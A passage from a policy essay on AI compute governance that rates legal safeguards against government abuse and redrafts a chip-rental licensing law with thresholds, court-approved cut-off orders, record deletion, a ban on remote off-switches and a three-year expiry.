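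Spreading compute among more owners reduces customers' dependence on any one company, but it is a poor remedy for abuse by the state. A customer rejected by one provider can go to another, and informal pressure is less likely to work on 50 independent companies than on five. A valid legal order addressed to all 50 removes much of that advantage. The spread also gives a government more companies to ask for help with surveillance, and it does nothing to stop a state from reading ten million people's messages, which it could do with 300 chips. It also makes dangerous training runs harder to police, which is why Barnett wants the supply chain to stay concentrated.

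### Safeguards against a hostile government

Most safeguards work against an official who breaks the rules, but fewer work against a government that wants to change them. The ratings below are judgements that assume courts are independent and the government obeys their rulings.

| Safeguard | Against the executive alone | Against the executive and legislature together |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Strong if a statute fixes it | Weak |
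| Court orders | Strong | Weak, unless the constitution requires them |
| Ban on reuse | Moderate, since breaches are hard to prove | Weak |
| Deletion of records | Strong | Strong for records already deleted |
| Yes-or-no verification | Moderate, if officials can't change the question | Weak |
| Several key holders | Strong if the executive can't appoint or dismiss enough of them | Moderate if enough of them are abroad |
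| Public log | Moderate, since pressure can be informal | Moderate, if others keep copies of past entries |
| Expiry date | Strong if existing orders expire too | Weak, since the legislature can renew the law |

Courts can hold an executive to the words of a statute. Judge Lin did so in August 2026 when she ruled for Anthropic in a dispute over a government designation, but in late September the D.C. Circuit upheld a similar designation under a more broadly worded law. Precise drafting therefore matters as much as judicial review. If a government ignores its courts, most of the legal protections stop working at once.

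Limits on state power last longest when the data or equipment needed to exceed them doesn't exist. Nobody can search a register that was never compiled, and a legislature that repeals a ban on remote off-switches still has to wait years for chips that contain them. This is a strong argument against building off-switches into chips merely because the present government promises to use them carefully. Timed location checks are less dangerous because they can't stop a chip from working.

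### The licensing example redrafted

The original proposal sets its threshold by the size of the provider's cluster, allows cut-off orders on any grounds and has no expiry date. This version adds the limits that legislators could apply with existing tools:

> (1) A provider needs a licence to rent more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to one customer, counting linked accounts and resellers, and must identify that customer before exceeding this amount. A company that uses more than this amount of its own compute must register, and inspectors may count its chips but not examine its data or code. (2) The licensing office must grant and renew a licence for any provider that meets these duties, and may not add other conditions. (3) The provider keeps customer records and deletes them one year after the rental ends. The office learns only who the customer is and that the customer has exceeded the threshold.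 To see more, any public body needs a court order naming the customer and the suspected offence. No public body may use the office's information for another purpose. (4) The office may order a cut-off only to stop a serious offence listed in this law, and a judge must approve the order after hearing the customer. In an emergency the office may act first, but the order ends after seven days unless a judge confirms it, and the office may not repeat it on the same facts. (5) An order takes effect only once it appears in a public log, which may withhold the customer's name until the hearing. (6) This law does not authorise anyone to require a mechanism that disables chips remotely. (7) Only the legislature may lower the threshold. The law and all orders under it expire after three years unless the legislature renews them.

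The office and the judge share control of cut-off orders. Misusing an order beyond seven days requires capturing both, but capturing either one is enough to block an order. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured, the chance of such misuse is 1 per cent and the chance of blocking is 19 per cent. The chips do not need shared keys, because the redraft creates no remote off-switch.

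The limits leave a gap in enforcement. A developer could still split a large training run among 32 providers without identifying itself, because detecting this would require records on much smaller customers. The redraft also can't prevent a government from surveilling its population with a few hundred chips of its own. Preventing that requires a separate statute limiting what the state may do with people's data, whoever owns the hardware.
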